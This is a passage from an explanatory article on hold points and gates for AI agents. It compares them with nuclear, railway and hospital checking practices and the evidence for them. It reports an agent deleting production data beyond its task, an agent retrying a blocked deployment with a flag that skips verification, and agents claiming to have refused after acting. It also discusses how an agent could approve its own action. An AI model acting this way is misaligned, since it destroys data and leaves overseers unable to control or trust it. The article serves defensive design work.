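# Hold points for AI agents: checking an action after it is chosen and before it is carried out

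## What a hold point is and where it sits in an AI agent's work

A hold point is a step, fixed in advance, where work must stop until a named party releases it. The term comes from industrial quality control. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses it in its rules for packages that carry radioactive material. If a job has mandatory hold points, the licensed company must mark them in its documents beforehand. At each one, a representative designated by the company must witness or inspect the work, and work should not proceed without that person's consent. The same rule requires that the inspectors not be the people who did the work.

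Software designers now build similar stops for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out, and reading the result. A gate is the software that stops a chosen action at a hold point and then releases it, rejects it or returns it to the agent.

The literatures on industrial hold points and AI agents are mostly separate, and the AI papers tend to use other terms. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses "pre-action authorization", *KAIJU* (2026) uses "execution gate", and *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "commit adapter". Much of the evidence about agents therefore concerns gates that function as hold points but are called something else. The separation also means that a result about plant workers is at best a reason to expect something similar of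 a language model.

### One pass through the loop

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to action. The developer lists the available operations, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and other software runs it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the user's machine, and the request. The model reads all this (its context) and writes a tool call, which names the tool, `shell`, and gives its arguments: the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command,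 appends the output to the conversation, and sends it all back to the model, which can then use the file's contents to choose its next step. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens, and that the main product is often the files it changed rather than the closing message.

A read action, such as printing a file's contents, only retrieves information. A write action changes something outside the agent, such as by deleting, paying, sending or publishing. Hold points mostly concern write actions, but a tool's name alone doesn't always show which kind an action is. The command `find` normally lists files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs the plain form without asking, and in its manual mode stops for approval when that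 option is present. *KAIJU* grades a read-only query 0, a write 1 and a deletion 2, and allows the same tool to have different grades depending on its arguments.

### Selection and commit

Selection is the model's choice of an action. Commit is the moment the action takes effect outside the model. In the README case, the harness carries out the action as soon as the model selects it, but it doesn't have to. The model does nothing while it waits for a result, so the harness can hold the call for as long as a check takes.

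The interval between choosing an action and carrying it out is a good place for a check because the action is fully specified and nothing has happened yet. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how a user's request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and only at the end a concrete operation with all its parameters. Someone who approves the plan is approving only a description, because the parameters that determine what will change may not exist yet. The paper also warns that approval can go stale because evidence expires, a policy changes, or the action changes after the approver has looked at it. A release therefore needs to cover the exact call that then runs.

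A call can be fully specified without showing a reviewer what it will do. If the agent writes a script to a file and then calls for the file to run, the call determines what will happen, but the reviewer has to open the script to find out what that is. Some tools also leave the operator no time to check a call before it runs. Anthropic notes that when its own servers run a tool, such as web search, execution has usually finished by the time the developer's software receives a record of it. Any hold point for those calls would have to be on the provider's side.

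### The wrong database

Suppose an operator tells an agent to delete an unused test database. The agent lists the company's databases, picks one, and writes a call to a deletion tool with the identifier `db-7f3a`, which belongs to the production database that holds the live customer records. The operator did want a deletion, the agent chose the right tool, and the call is well formed, but it would delete the wrong database.

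Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, treat this as an error type of its own. They write an executed action as

$$a = \langle t, \hat{B}, x \rangle$$

where $t$ is the tool, $\hat{B}$ the set of things in the world that the agent has picked out as targets, and $x$ the remaining arguments. With a single target $\hat{e}$, and with $t^*$ and $e^*$ for the tool and target that the user meant, the failure is the case

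$$t = t^* \;\wedge\; \hat{e} \neq e^*.$$

A test that scores only the choice of tool counts using the right tool on the wrong target as a success. In their own test, with 60 tasks and five models, no method picked the wrong tool, but the methods that acted without first settling the target acted on the wrong one in 24 to 26% of runs. They built the tasks around ambiguous names and near-duplicate records, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that skill at choosing tools offers little protection against choosing the wrong target.

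Nuclear plant operators faced this problem well before AI agents existed. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984) describes an operator at the Turkey Point plant in Florida who meant to lock closed two valves on Unit 3, which was shutting down for refuelling. He instead locked closed the matching valves on Unit 4, which was running at power, and so disabled its containment spray, a safety system. The valves on the two units had identical tags, and the same keys opened both units. A second operator later found the Unit 3 valves open and closed them, unaware of the error on Unit 4. Nobody verified the work, and the error went unnoticed for more than 28 hours, until a routine monthly test revealed it. The plant then colour-coded the locks and cut different keys for each unit.

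It was not an isolated event. Persinko and Ramey-Smith (1986), in *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*, examined 35 such errors (a "train" is one of several redundant sets of safety equipment) and judged that poor labelling contributed to 54% of them. Database identifiers are also poor labels, because a reader can't tell from `db-7f3a` that customers depend on that database.

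Something close to the database version of the example above happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, except that nobody had asked its agent to delete anything. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle. The volume held production data. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent, when asked to explain, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, but the mismatch between the agent's task and what it deleted is clear without that account.

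The aftermath shows that the system receiving the call partly determines when commit happens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. At the time of the incident, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, while the same deletion through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

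### What a self-check and a gate have to go on

In a self-check, the person or AI agent about to act checks their own intended action. Industry often teaches this as STAR (stop, think, act, review). In a training exercise from EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, a trainee practises on a light switch. The trainee repeats back the instruction, confirms that the switch is for the right room, touches it, pauses, turns it on, and reports back.

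In a self-check, an agent's model rereads its own call before sending it, using the context it already has. If that context contains the right identifier and the model wrote down a different one, rereading may well catch the mistake. Rereading is less likely to help when the context itself is wrong. For example, if an outdated note labels `db-7f3a` as the test database, the model will find that its call agrees with the note.

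Independent verification is a check by a second party who works from separate evidence, not from the first party's account. Having a second person check is not enough on its own. In another Turkey Point event, in April 1983, a worker closed the wrong steam valves, and Persinko and Ramey-Smith report that staff then incorrectly verified the valve positions for five days. According to the NRC's summary of the same event, operators misidentified the valves and no independent verification took place. The accounts are compatible if people checked but started from the same misidentification. The technical term for this is dependence, the degree to which a checker tends to fail on the same cases as the party being checked.

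An out-of-band gate runs outside the agent's own context and privileges, so the agent can neither release its own action nor skip the check. Many ordinary safety checks don't meet that standard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a pre-check blocked a software deployment, but the agent had access to a flag that skips verification and tried again with it.

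An out-of-band gate keeps the agent from controlling the release, but it may still lack the information to decide well. The automatic reviewer that Anthropic describes receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's commentary or the results of earlier calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching it. However, when the user has never named an identifier, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got it from a query or made it up. Given only "delete the unused test database" and `db-7f3a`, such a reviewer might stop the call because the target is unconfirmed, but it couldn't know that the target is a production database. A gate needs its own source for that, such as an inventory that lists each database with its purpose and owner.

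The table shows the example in four situations, with a gate that looks up the identifier in an inventory the agent cannot edit and stops any deletion of a production database.

| Situation | Self-check by the agent | Gate with its own inventory |
|---|---|---|
| The context has the right identifier; the model wrote another | May catch the slip | Stops the call |
| An old note in the context labels production as "test" | Probably passes the call, since the note agrees with it | Stops the call |
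| The inventory wrongly lists production as a test database | Depends on what else is in the context | Releases the call |
| The call is correct, but the inventory wrongly lists the test database as production | Passes the call, rightly | Stops the call |

The third row shows a missed error, where the gate releases a wrong action. The fourth shows a false hold, where the gate stops a correct and authorised action. Software papers usually call these false negatives and false positives. Both results depend on the quality of the inventory. A gate that relied on the agent's old note instead would do no better than the self-check in the second row.

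### Instructions, permissions, sandboxes and logs

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never touch production", is the simplest of the safeguards that people often wrongly describe as gates. It affects which calls the model is likely to write, but it can't stop a call that the model writes anyway. An agent that mistakes the production database `db-7f3a` for the test database can follow the instruction as it understands it and still delete the customer records. Anthropic's documentation also distinguishes prompt instructions, which shape what Claude tries to do, from permission rules, which the Claude Code software enforces. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares this with the distinction in reinforcement learning between training a system so that it tends to act safely and making the unsafe actions unavailable. The gate described in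 the paper refuses every write call until a verification step has succeeded.

A permission fixed in advance binds the software, but it usually covers a class of actions. The PocketOS agent had found an access token on the machine where it was working. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the deletion request was properly authenticated, so Railway's interface carried it out like any other. An agent whose job includes deleting databases needs permission to delete them, and unless someone has limited that permission to particular databases, it also lets the agent delete the wrong one. Permissions and hold points can be set in the same file. Anthropic lets users write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or ask a person each time, and an "ask" rule is a hold point.

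A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and machines the agent can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the sandbox ("What can it touch?") from the approval ("When must it ask?"). A sandbox without access to production would have saved the database in the example. But if both databases are on the same server and the agent's job is to delete one of them, the sandbox has to allow deletions there, so it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong one. A sandbox can also cover less than users assume. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

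Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat logs of model and tool calls separately from approval gates, and value them for debugging, audits and failure analysis. *Faramesh* (2026) classes this kind of monitoring as post-execution and advisory, with no ability to block an action. In the example, the log would accurately record the deletion tool, the identifier `db-7f3a` and the time the production database was deleted.

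## Self-checks and hold points in industry, and whether they reduce human error

The operator at Turkey Point who locked the valves on the wrong unit had the right instruction and meant to follow it. This is a slip, an error in which someone intends the right action but carries out a different one. In a mistake, the intention is wrong, for example because the procedure names the wrong valve. Industrial plants use a small set of checking practices against both kinds of error, and most of these work better against slips than against mistakes.

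Two US documents cover this set of tools. The Department of Energy offers its two-volume *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) as a reference for anyone in its community. *Human Performance* (2007), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, adapts the approach to fossil-fuel power stations. EPRI took its tools from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and the military, and suggests that a plant can introduce a few at a time over several years.

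EPRI also uses a common division of work by how much thought it takes. Skill-based work, such as turning a familiar switch, is routine and needs little attention. In rule-based work, a person recognises a situation and applies a known rule. Knowledge-based work means reasoning through a situation that no rule covers. Slips happen mostly in skill-based work, and self-checking helps most there.

### How each practice works

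Suppose a procedure tells a worker to close valve 3-CS-12 on Unit 3. Under STAR (stop, think, act, review), the worker first stops in front of the valve and puts other work aside. The worker then thinks: they compare the tag with the number in the procedure, decide what should happen when the valve closes (for example, a flow reading should fall to zero), and decide what to do if it doesn't. While closing the valve, the worker keeps a hand and both eyes on it, because it is easy to look away and then turn the valve next to it by mistake. Finally, the worker reviews the result by confirming that the flow fell. If anything doesn't match at any step, the worker stops and asks.

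STAR (stop, think, act, review) is suited to catching slips, because a worker who intends to close valve 3-CS-12 but has reached for 4-CS-12 can see the difference. It does little when the procedure itself names the wrong valve. Rereading a call likewise does little to help an agent that is relying on an outdated note. STAR also adds little to diagnosis or planning, where there is often no single action to stop before.

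In a peer check, the worker asks a colleague to stand alongside, points to the valve and says what is about to happen. The colleague compares that with the procedure. The worker turns the handle only when both agree, while the colleague watches and is ready to interrupt. Peer checks are usually informal, and nobody signs for them. They target the same slips as STAR, but add a second person who hasn't been absorbed in the job.

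Concurrent verification is the formal version, in which a second qualified person confirms the component and the intended action before the worker acts, watches the action, and signs for it. Plants use it where an error would cause immediate harm that a later check could not prevent.

Independent verification comes after the action. A second person goes to the equipment alone, uses the documents to find the valve, and checks its position. This can expose a wrong identification that two people standing at the same valve might share. Because it finds errors only after they are made, it suits equipment that can be in the wrong position for a while without causing damage, such as a standby pump. It does not suit actions that destroy something, because it can only confirm the loss.

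In a plant, a check made before an action tends to lose some independence, because the first person is already pointing at a valve when the second arrives. A gate for an AI agent can check an action beforehand and stay independent, because it can work from its own evidence.

Three-way communication guards against misheard instructions, but not against instructions that were wrong from the start. The sender gives the message, the receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. If the control room says "close 3-CS-12" and the field operator repeats "4-CS-12", the sender can correct the mistake before anyone operates a valve. EPRI also lists the phonetic alphabet, which helps distinguish letters that sound alike, such as B and D.

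Place-keeping helps workers keep track of where they are in a long procedure. The worker circles a step's number when starting it and puts a slash through the circle when finishing it. If a phone call interrupts the work, the marks show where to resume, which prevents skipped and repeated steps. They don't show whether the worker did the step on the right equipment.

| Practice | When it happens | Error it is meant to stop | Error it tends to miss |
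|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Just before, during and after the act | The worker's own slip | A wrong instruction or belief |
| Peer check | Just before and during the act | A slip the worker doesn't notice | A misunderstanding both people share |
| Concurrent verification | Just before and during the act | A slip with immediate harm | A misidentification both people share |
| Independent verification | After the act | A wrong equipment position that has gone unnoticed | Harm that has already happened |
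| Three-way communication | When someone gives an instruction | A misheard message | A wrong message, correctly heard |
| Place-keeping | Throughout a procedure | A skipped or repeated step | A step done on the wrong equipment |

### Critical steps, error precursors and hold points

Plants cannot put two people at every valve, so they choose where to use stronger checks based on how much harm an error would do and how likely it is.

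A critical step is an action that will cause serious and irreversible harm if someone performs it wrongly. Draining a tank may be one, because the contents could go into the wrong line, but filling in the log afterwards isn't. A step is critical only if nothing later in the work could prevent the harm. For example, closing a valve is critical if the plant needs that valve open a second later, but not if a test will show the error before anyone depends on the valve.

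Error precursors are conditions that make an error more likely. EPRI sorts them into task demands, individual capabilities, work environment and human nature. Time pressure is a task demand, inexperience with the job is a matter of individual capability, and identical tags on two units are part of the work environment. Human nature includes habits such as assuming that today's job is the same as yesterday's. Supervisors can look for these conditions before work starts, in what EPRI calls a pre-job brief, and remove some of them. Turkey Point did this with new locks and keys, which protect even a worker who forgets to self-check.

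A plant has most reason to use concurrent verification or a hold point at a critical step with many precursors. A critical step with few precursors still deserves protection, since a rare error there would have serious consequences. For a harmless step with many precursors, a self-check and a better label may be enough.

The practices described so far rely on the worker to start them or on a colleague to speak up. A hold point takes the decision to continue away from the person doing the work. In US nuclear plants, the legal basis for hold points is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, which sets the criteria for quality assurance. It defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give "adequate confidence" that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service (text republished by CustomsMobile). The company may delegate quality assurance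 work to contractors or consultants, but it remains responsible for it.

Criterion X of the appendix covers inspection and contains the hold point. The NRC uses nearly the same wording in its rule on storing spent nuclear fuel. That rule also covers work that nobody can inspect directly, which the company must control by monitoring the methods, equipment and people. The company must both inspect and monitor if either alone would be inadequate.

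A hold point has to come at a set place in the work. In construction, for example, an inspector has to check the position of reinforcing steel before the crew pours concrete over it, because nobody can see the steel afterwards. Quality engineers distinguish a hold point, where the crew must wait for the inspector, from a witness point, where the crew notifies the inspector but may carry on if nobody turns up. An inspector's absence at a hold point therefore delays the work but doesn't make it less safe.

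A hold point guarantees that work stops, but not that the inspector then checks it well. Evidence on how well inspectors check comes mostly from other fields and is mixed.

### Evidence on self-checking

EPRI writes that human performance programmes are "proven to reduce errors" and cites three trends. Significant events at US nuclear units fell from 2.38 per unit per year in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999, according to NRC data. Department of Energy occurrences caused by human error fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,500 between 1995 and 2000. Naval air mishaps caused by human error fell from 14 to 8 between 1977 and 1992.

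These are large improvements, but none of the three has a comparison group. The nuclear figure fell by almost 99% while plants were also changing their training, equipment and maintenance, and many significant events begin with equipment rather than people. The trends are compatible with either a large or a small benefit from self-checking. They also cover whole programmes, so they can't separate the effect of STAR from that of pre-job briefs or better procedures.

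There is surprisingly little controlled evidence on STAR itself, given how widely it is taught. A direct test would randomly assign workers to use it or not, give them the same tasks, and count the errors. EPRI's summary cites no such test.

The closest substitute is pointing and calling, which Japanese railway workers have used for about a century. The Japan Times (2008) repeats a story that it began with Yasoichi Hori, a steam-train driver with failing eyesight who called out each signal for his fireman to confirm. A railway manual included the calls by 1913, and the pointing came later. To check an open valve, a worker looks at it, calls "Valve open!", points at it with an exaggerated movement, and calls "OK!" Like STAR, the method makes the worker deliberately pause and look at the target before acting, but it differs in that a supervisor can see and hear the check.

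Researchers have tested pointing and calling in the laboratory since 1965, when Kiyomiya and colleagues asked people to respond to one of five visual stimuli. *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) reports a test based on that design. According to *How can psychology contribute to safety?* (Haga, 2017), coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button for each colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The experimenters randomly assigned them to point and call before pressing, just point, just call, or do neither.

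The group that pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than the other groups. Pointing alone also reduced errors. Calling alone appeared to help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups, so people don't seem to have made fewer errors simply by slowing down.

The best-known figures come from a Japan Times report of a 1994 test by the Railway Technical Research Institute. Workers doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special precaution and 0.38 when they pointed and called, a fall of 84%. (EPRI's figure of 2.38 events per nuclear unit is unrelated.) The test resembles the experiment by Haga and colleagues, but the newspaper does not name the study, and it got the figures from a safety association that teaches the technique.

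*The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) summarises explanations Haga's group proposed for why pointing and calling might work. The technique may ensure that workers look at the target, keep their attention on it, help them remember it because they say it aloud, let them take it in through more than one sense, and make them more alert through movement. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) used five experiments to test five such functions, including faster eye movement to the target and stronger memory.

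Shinohara's group ran their own test, in which 20 people judged pairs of digits by one of three rules. A cue before each pair showed which rule applied. When the rule kept changing, participants who pointed at the cue and called it out responded faster, but no more accurately. Only 199 of the 7,992 recorded responses were wrong, so there was little room for accuracy to improve. The result suggests pointing and calling helps people bring the right rule to mind, but it doesn't independently confirm the large fall in errors found in the button-pressing task.

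Three-way communication has some experimental support too. In *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2019) tested two spoken checks that railway staff use and found that each halved communication errors. Their summary describes both checks as well known but previously unconfirmed.

This makes it reasonable to believe that a deliberate pause with attention on the target reduces slips. But the button-pressing task was a favourable test, because participants could always see the correct colour and knew which button went with it, so every error was a failure of execution. The same check would not stop a worker with an outdated drawing, who would point at the wrong valve, call its name correctly and close it.

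### When the second check depends on the first

If a self-check can't catch a wrong belief, the obvious remedy is to add a second checker. Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps, and whether the benefit comes from having a second person or from hiding the first result, in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*.

The researchers recruited 209 students and analysed data from 183. Participants searched 12 screens, each with 160 Japanese characters, and clicked on every instance of four target characters. Six of the screens each contained 12 targets, surrounded by 48 characters of similar shape. In the four kinds of double check, either the same person or a different one did the second search, and the characters clicked in the first search either stayed red or went back to black. A fifth group searched only once.

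All four kinds of double check missed fewer targets than a single search. With the red marks visible, two people missed fewer targets than one person searching twice. When the marks disappeared, one person searching twice improved significantly and did about as well as a pair. For this task, making the second search independent mattered more than having a second person do it.

People who rechecked their own visible marks finished the second search significantly faster than people doing a single check, perhaps because seeing the marks made them confident they were done. Masuda and colleagues do not settle on a cause, since the red marks might also have drawn attention away from what the first search had missed.

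The errors here were lapses of attention, which can vary from one search to the next. A person who believed the wrong character was a target would probably repeat the error on a clean screen. Hiding the first result removes one source of dependence between the searches, but a misunderstanding can still affect both.

The scoring also favored the independent checks. A wrongly clicked character counted as an error only if it was clicked in both searches. There were no such errors when the first marks were hidden, compared with averages of 0.12 for one person and 0.36 for two people when the marks were visible. Two separate searches are unlikely to produce the same stray click, so requiring agreement explains some of that result. The computer compared the two sets of clicks, whereas in a workshop somebody would have to do the comparison and could get it wrong.

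Railways often use the less effective kind of double check, in which the second checker can see the first checker's result. Masuda and colleagues mention checklists with the boxes for both checks side by side, and bolts that still carry the first checker's chalk mark when the second checker arrives. To make these checks independent, railways would have to wipe off the chalk or print separate forms, and each check would take longer. 佐々木, 遠藤 and 石瀬 describe a related weakness at the railway company JR East in *信号の保全・工事におけるヒューマンエラーの研究*, a study of human error in signal work. The company tests signalling equipment with double-checked checklists, but the person in charge may not notice when an assistant makes a mistake during the test.

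Adding more checkers may not catch more errors. Masuda and colleagues describe an experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka (2003) in which people checked the printed addresses on envelopes. When everyone checked the same things, groups of three or more detected a smaller share of the errors than pairs did. In a separate bottle-sorting task, where each person had a different thing to check, detection improved with more people. Shimakura and Tanaka ran no statistical tests. Shigemori later found in a proofreading task that people made less effort when they believed others were also checking, whether they thought they were first, second or third to check. Psychologists call this social loafing, and EPRI includes it in its chapter on team errors.

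### Double-checking medicines

Researchers have studied double checks in real work mainly in hospitals. In an independent double check of a medicine, a second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without seeing the first nurse's answer. Professional bodies recommend the practice, but Masuda and colleagues found hardly any research that tested whether independence itself helps. The exception they discuss is an experiment in which White and colleagues (2010) redesigned a chemotherapy checklist to protect independence. Nurses using the new checklist were no better at detecting the errors that those changes addressed. The new checklist also differed from the old one in other ways, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of independence.

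A large benefit from double-checking may be hard to find in hospitals because the second nurse rarely checks independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses checked independently for about 1% of those, and for more than 90% the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Across the 3,563 doses, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors.

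That result is weak evidence against independent checks, because there were so few of them. The comparison group was also small, since nurses omitted the check for only 6 or 7% of the doses. For medicines where the double check was optional, errors were less common when nurses chose to do one. The checks may have worked, or the nurses who asked for one may already have been more careful.

Double-checking also takes a second nurse away from other patients. Masuda and colleagues cite a survey by Jarman and colleagues (2002) in which nurses viewed single checking more favourably in some respects, including workload. If a hospital uses a second nurse, it would make sense to limit double-checks to a few dangerous medicines and have that nurse do the calculation from scratch.

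### The surgical checklist

The most prominent evidence that planned pauses save lives comes from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. It has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site, the procedure, allergies and antibiotics. The pauses resemble hold points, although the team that does the work usually also decides whether it can proceed.

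Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Both falls were statistically significant, but the study had no control hospitals. Deaths might have fallen for other reasons in the same period, and staff who knew researchers were following their patients may have taken more care generally. The checklist also came with local teams and training, so the study tested the pauses as part of an organised effort to change how operating rooms worked.

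*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger test under ordinary conditions. It compared the three months before checklists were adopted with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

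The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This allows for a modest benefit, but one close to the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues saw is well outside the range. The before-and-after study had no control group, so an unrelated worsening could have hidden some benefit, although it would have had to be large and happen across the province at the same time.

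### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between the railway laboratory and the Ontario hospitals comes from what the researchers counted. Haga and colleagues counted wrong button presses, which a pause before each press directly affects. Urbach and colleagues counted deaths and complications, most of which have causes that no checklist item addresses. A checklist could prevent half of all wrong-site operations and leave a province's death rate almost unchanged, because wrong-site operations are rare. Outcome studies are the right way to test whether a practice saves lives, but they can easily miss a reduction in a particular error.

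The practice that a study tests also often differs from the written procedure. In a laboratory, the experimenter can see whether a participant points. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of the checklist, but researchers can't tell from a completed form whether the surgeon stopped and listened. Even in the study by Haynes and colleagues, where researchers were following the process, staff completed all six tracked safety measures for only 57% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before.

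Kyoto University Hospital's *確認不足によるエラーに対するアンケート結果* (2016), a small internal survey about errors from insufficient checking, shows a similar gap between policy and practice. Among the clinical departments that replied, 15 recommended pointing and calling, but only 8 reported that most of their staff did it, and 17 reported that hardly anyone did. The gap was smaller among the nursing units, where 31 recommended it and 26 reported that most staff did it. The departments and units were reporting on themselves, so the practice may have been less common than these figures suggest.

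Embarrassment may be part of the reason. The Japan Times reports that even Japanese companies have to work to help staff overcome it, and quotes Haga on the difficulty of persuading workers in overseas factories to take up the practice. People can stop doing the less visible practices without anyone noticing. A worker can sign for an independent verification after following the first worker to the valve, and the record will look the same as if the check had been independent. In a handbook for people who assess its sites, the Department of Energy (2014) tells them to look at whether such verifications are "truly performed independently".

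Shinohara and colleagues warn that when operators must point and call at every signal in a job with many signals, the extra work can cause fatigue and errors from time pressure. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show what happens after years of calling out signals that are almost always correct. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day face the same problem of repetitive checking. Plants can limit the load by keeping the strongest checks for critical steps, but someone has to identify those steps first.

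## How the practices have been carried over to AI agents

Some safety specialists have explicitly applied the industrial practices to AI. Software designers have often developed similar checks from ideas in computer security, databases or code review.

The most direct extension is *The Second Performer* (Ko, 2026), which adds AI to Human and Organizational Performance (HOP) to form Human, AI, and Organizational Performance (HAOP). HOP is a school of workplace safety that treats error as normal and tries to design work so that a mistake doesn't become a disaster. Ko, a safety manager in manufacturing, uses "performer" for anything that can act, influence outcomes and introduce variability. The term covers an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, but not a program that summarises a report on request, which Ko considers a tool.

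HOP depends on people noticing that something is wrong and speaking up. A worker may hear an odd sound or feel uneasy about how a job is set up. Ko argues that an AI agent has no such unease and carries on when its information is incomplete. On this view, an agent needs validation rather than the good communication people need, such as data checks between steps and fixed limits that stop it when it drifts from the objective. If Ko is right, STAR transfers poorly to AI agents, because it relies on whoever is acting to notice that something is wrong.

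The claim is too strong as a description of current agents, which do sometimes ask a question or decline a task, but nobody can rely on them to do so. An agent's statement that it has stopped is also poor evidence that it did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, reports cases in which an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

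HAOP now includes a third performer, the organisation. It also now requires, at a minimum, that before any safety-critical AI workflow starts, people know when they may pause it and who has to respond. HAOP is still an argument about how to manage such systems, and Ko reports no test of it.

### A confirmation the agent cannot produce

*Human Authority*, a page on Michael Hildebrandt's website about AI in nuclear operations, distinguishes two kinds of control that HAOP does not. The first is an instruction to always ask the operator before recommending a safety action, which the model may not follow in unusual circumstances. The second is software that queues the action and blocks it until a confirmation arrives through a separate input channel. The model can't bypass this control because it can't generate the confirmation.

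This is an out-of-band gate, and it works only if the agent cannot access the confirmation channel. If the confirmation is a password in a file the agent can read, or a button on a page it can click, the agent can approve its own action. An operator can also approve an action for a bad reason, for example because the agent wrote an inaccurate summary for the approval screen.

The page also argues that operators should keep the final decision even when the AI is more accurate on routine tasks, because an undetected AI error in a nuclear plant could be severe. This argument covers only cases where the AI is wrong and the operator is right. Operators will also sometimes overrule a correct recommendation, so the net benefit depends on how often each happens. The page describes a design but reports no trial of it.

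*Think Before You Act* (2026) comes closer to a software version of STAR and includes a test. Its system, JevAct, checks selected tool calls after the agent proposes them and before they run. It combines programmed checks of the tool's current state with a separate model's judgement of the conversation, which must clear a threshold. All eight agents tested did better with JevAct on simulated telecom support tasks. Despite the paper's title, these checks happen outside the agent, so JevAct is a gate and its results are weak evidence about self-checks.

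### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The table matches each industrial practice with its nearest software counterpart.

| Industrial practice | Software counterpart | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | The agent rereads its own call before sending it | The model doesn't tire, but it rereads the same context, including any error in it |
| Peer check | A second model compares the call with the request | Two people differ; two copies of one model may share every blind spot |
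| Concurrent verification | A gate checks the call against its own records before it runs | The gate need not start from the agent's identification of the target |
| Independent verification | Software reads the changed system back after the call | Software can sometimes stage a change and inspect it before it takes effect |
| Three-way communication | The gate shows the user the exact target and waits for a yes | An agent can repeat an instruction perfectly and still pick the wrong record |
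| Place-keeping | A program outside the agent records which steps are complete | A model can report a step as done without having done it |
| List of critical steps | Rules that classify calls by tool, target and arguments | Plants write procedures in advance; an agent makes up its steps as it goes |
| Hold point | A gate that needs a release the agent cannot issue | Software can make the step impossible, but only on routes that pass through the gate |

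The largest difference is in how errors spread. A worker with an outdated drawing closes the wrong valve only on their own jobs. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of identifier, it does so in every session, at every company that uses it. Ko makes this point about wrongly specified objectives, which an AI system will keep pursuing at scale. Corrections also spread this way. A new rule in a gate applies to every session immediately, whereas a plant has to retrain its workers one at a time.

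Shared tendencies also make a model a doubtful reviewer of its own work. Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, argues that models trained on human approval tend to affirm whatever they are shown, and that telling one to act as a critic doesn't remove the tendency. IACDM, an eight-phase method for developing software with AI, instead gives the model lists of what each review must cover. Moreira tested 19 such lists, called lenses, on 12 projects. Every lens found at least one defect that the others missed, and the average overlap between lenses was 11%. This resembles the bottle-sorting experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka, in which more checkers helped when each had something different to look for. Moreira's test doesn't show that a model can find errors that it is unable to recognise under any instructions.

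Moreira also claims that a gate in a human process is only a social convention, which the people it constrains can waive, but industrial hold points can carry legal force. Still, a worker in a hurry can physically walk past an inspector's sign, while a program cannot reach a database if it has no working connection until the gate opens one.

### The gate, step by step

Published gates differ in detail, but their main steps fit one sequence, much of which appears in two designs. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out controls for agents that edit engineering models. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program for personal computers that logs agents' actions and holds some of them for human approval. For the deletion of `db-7f3a`, the sequence runs as follows.

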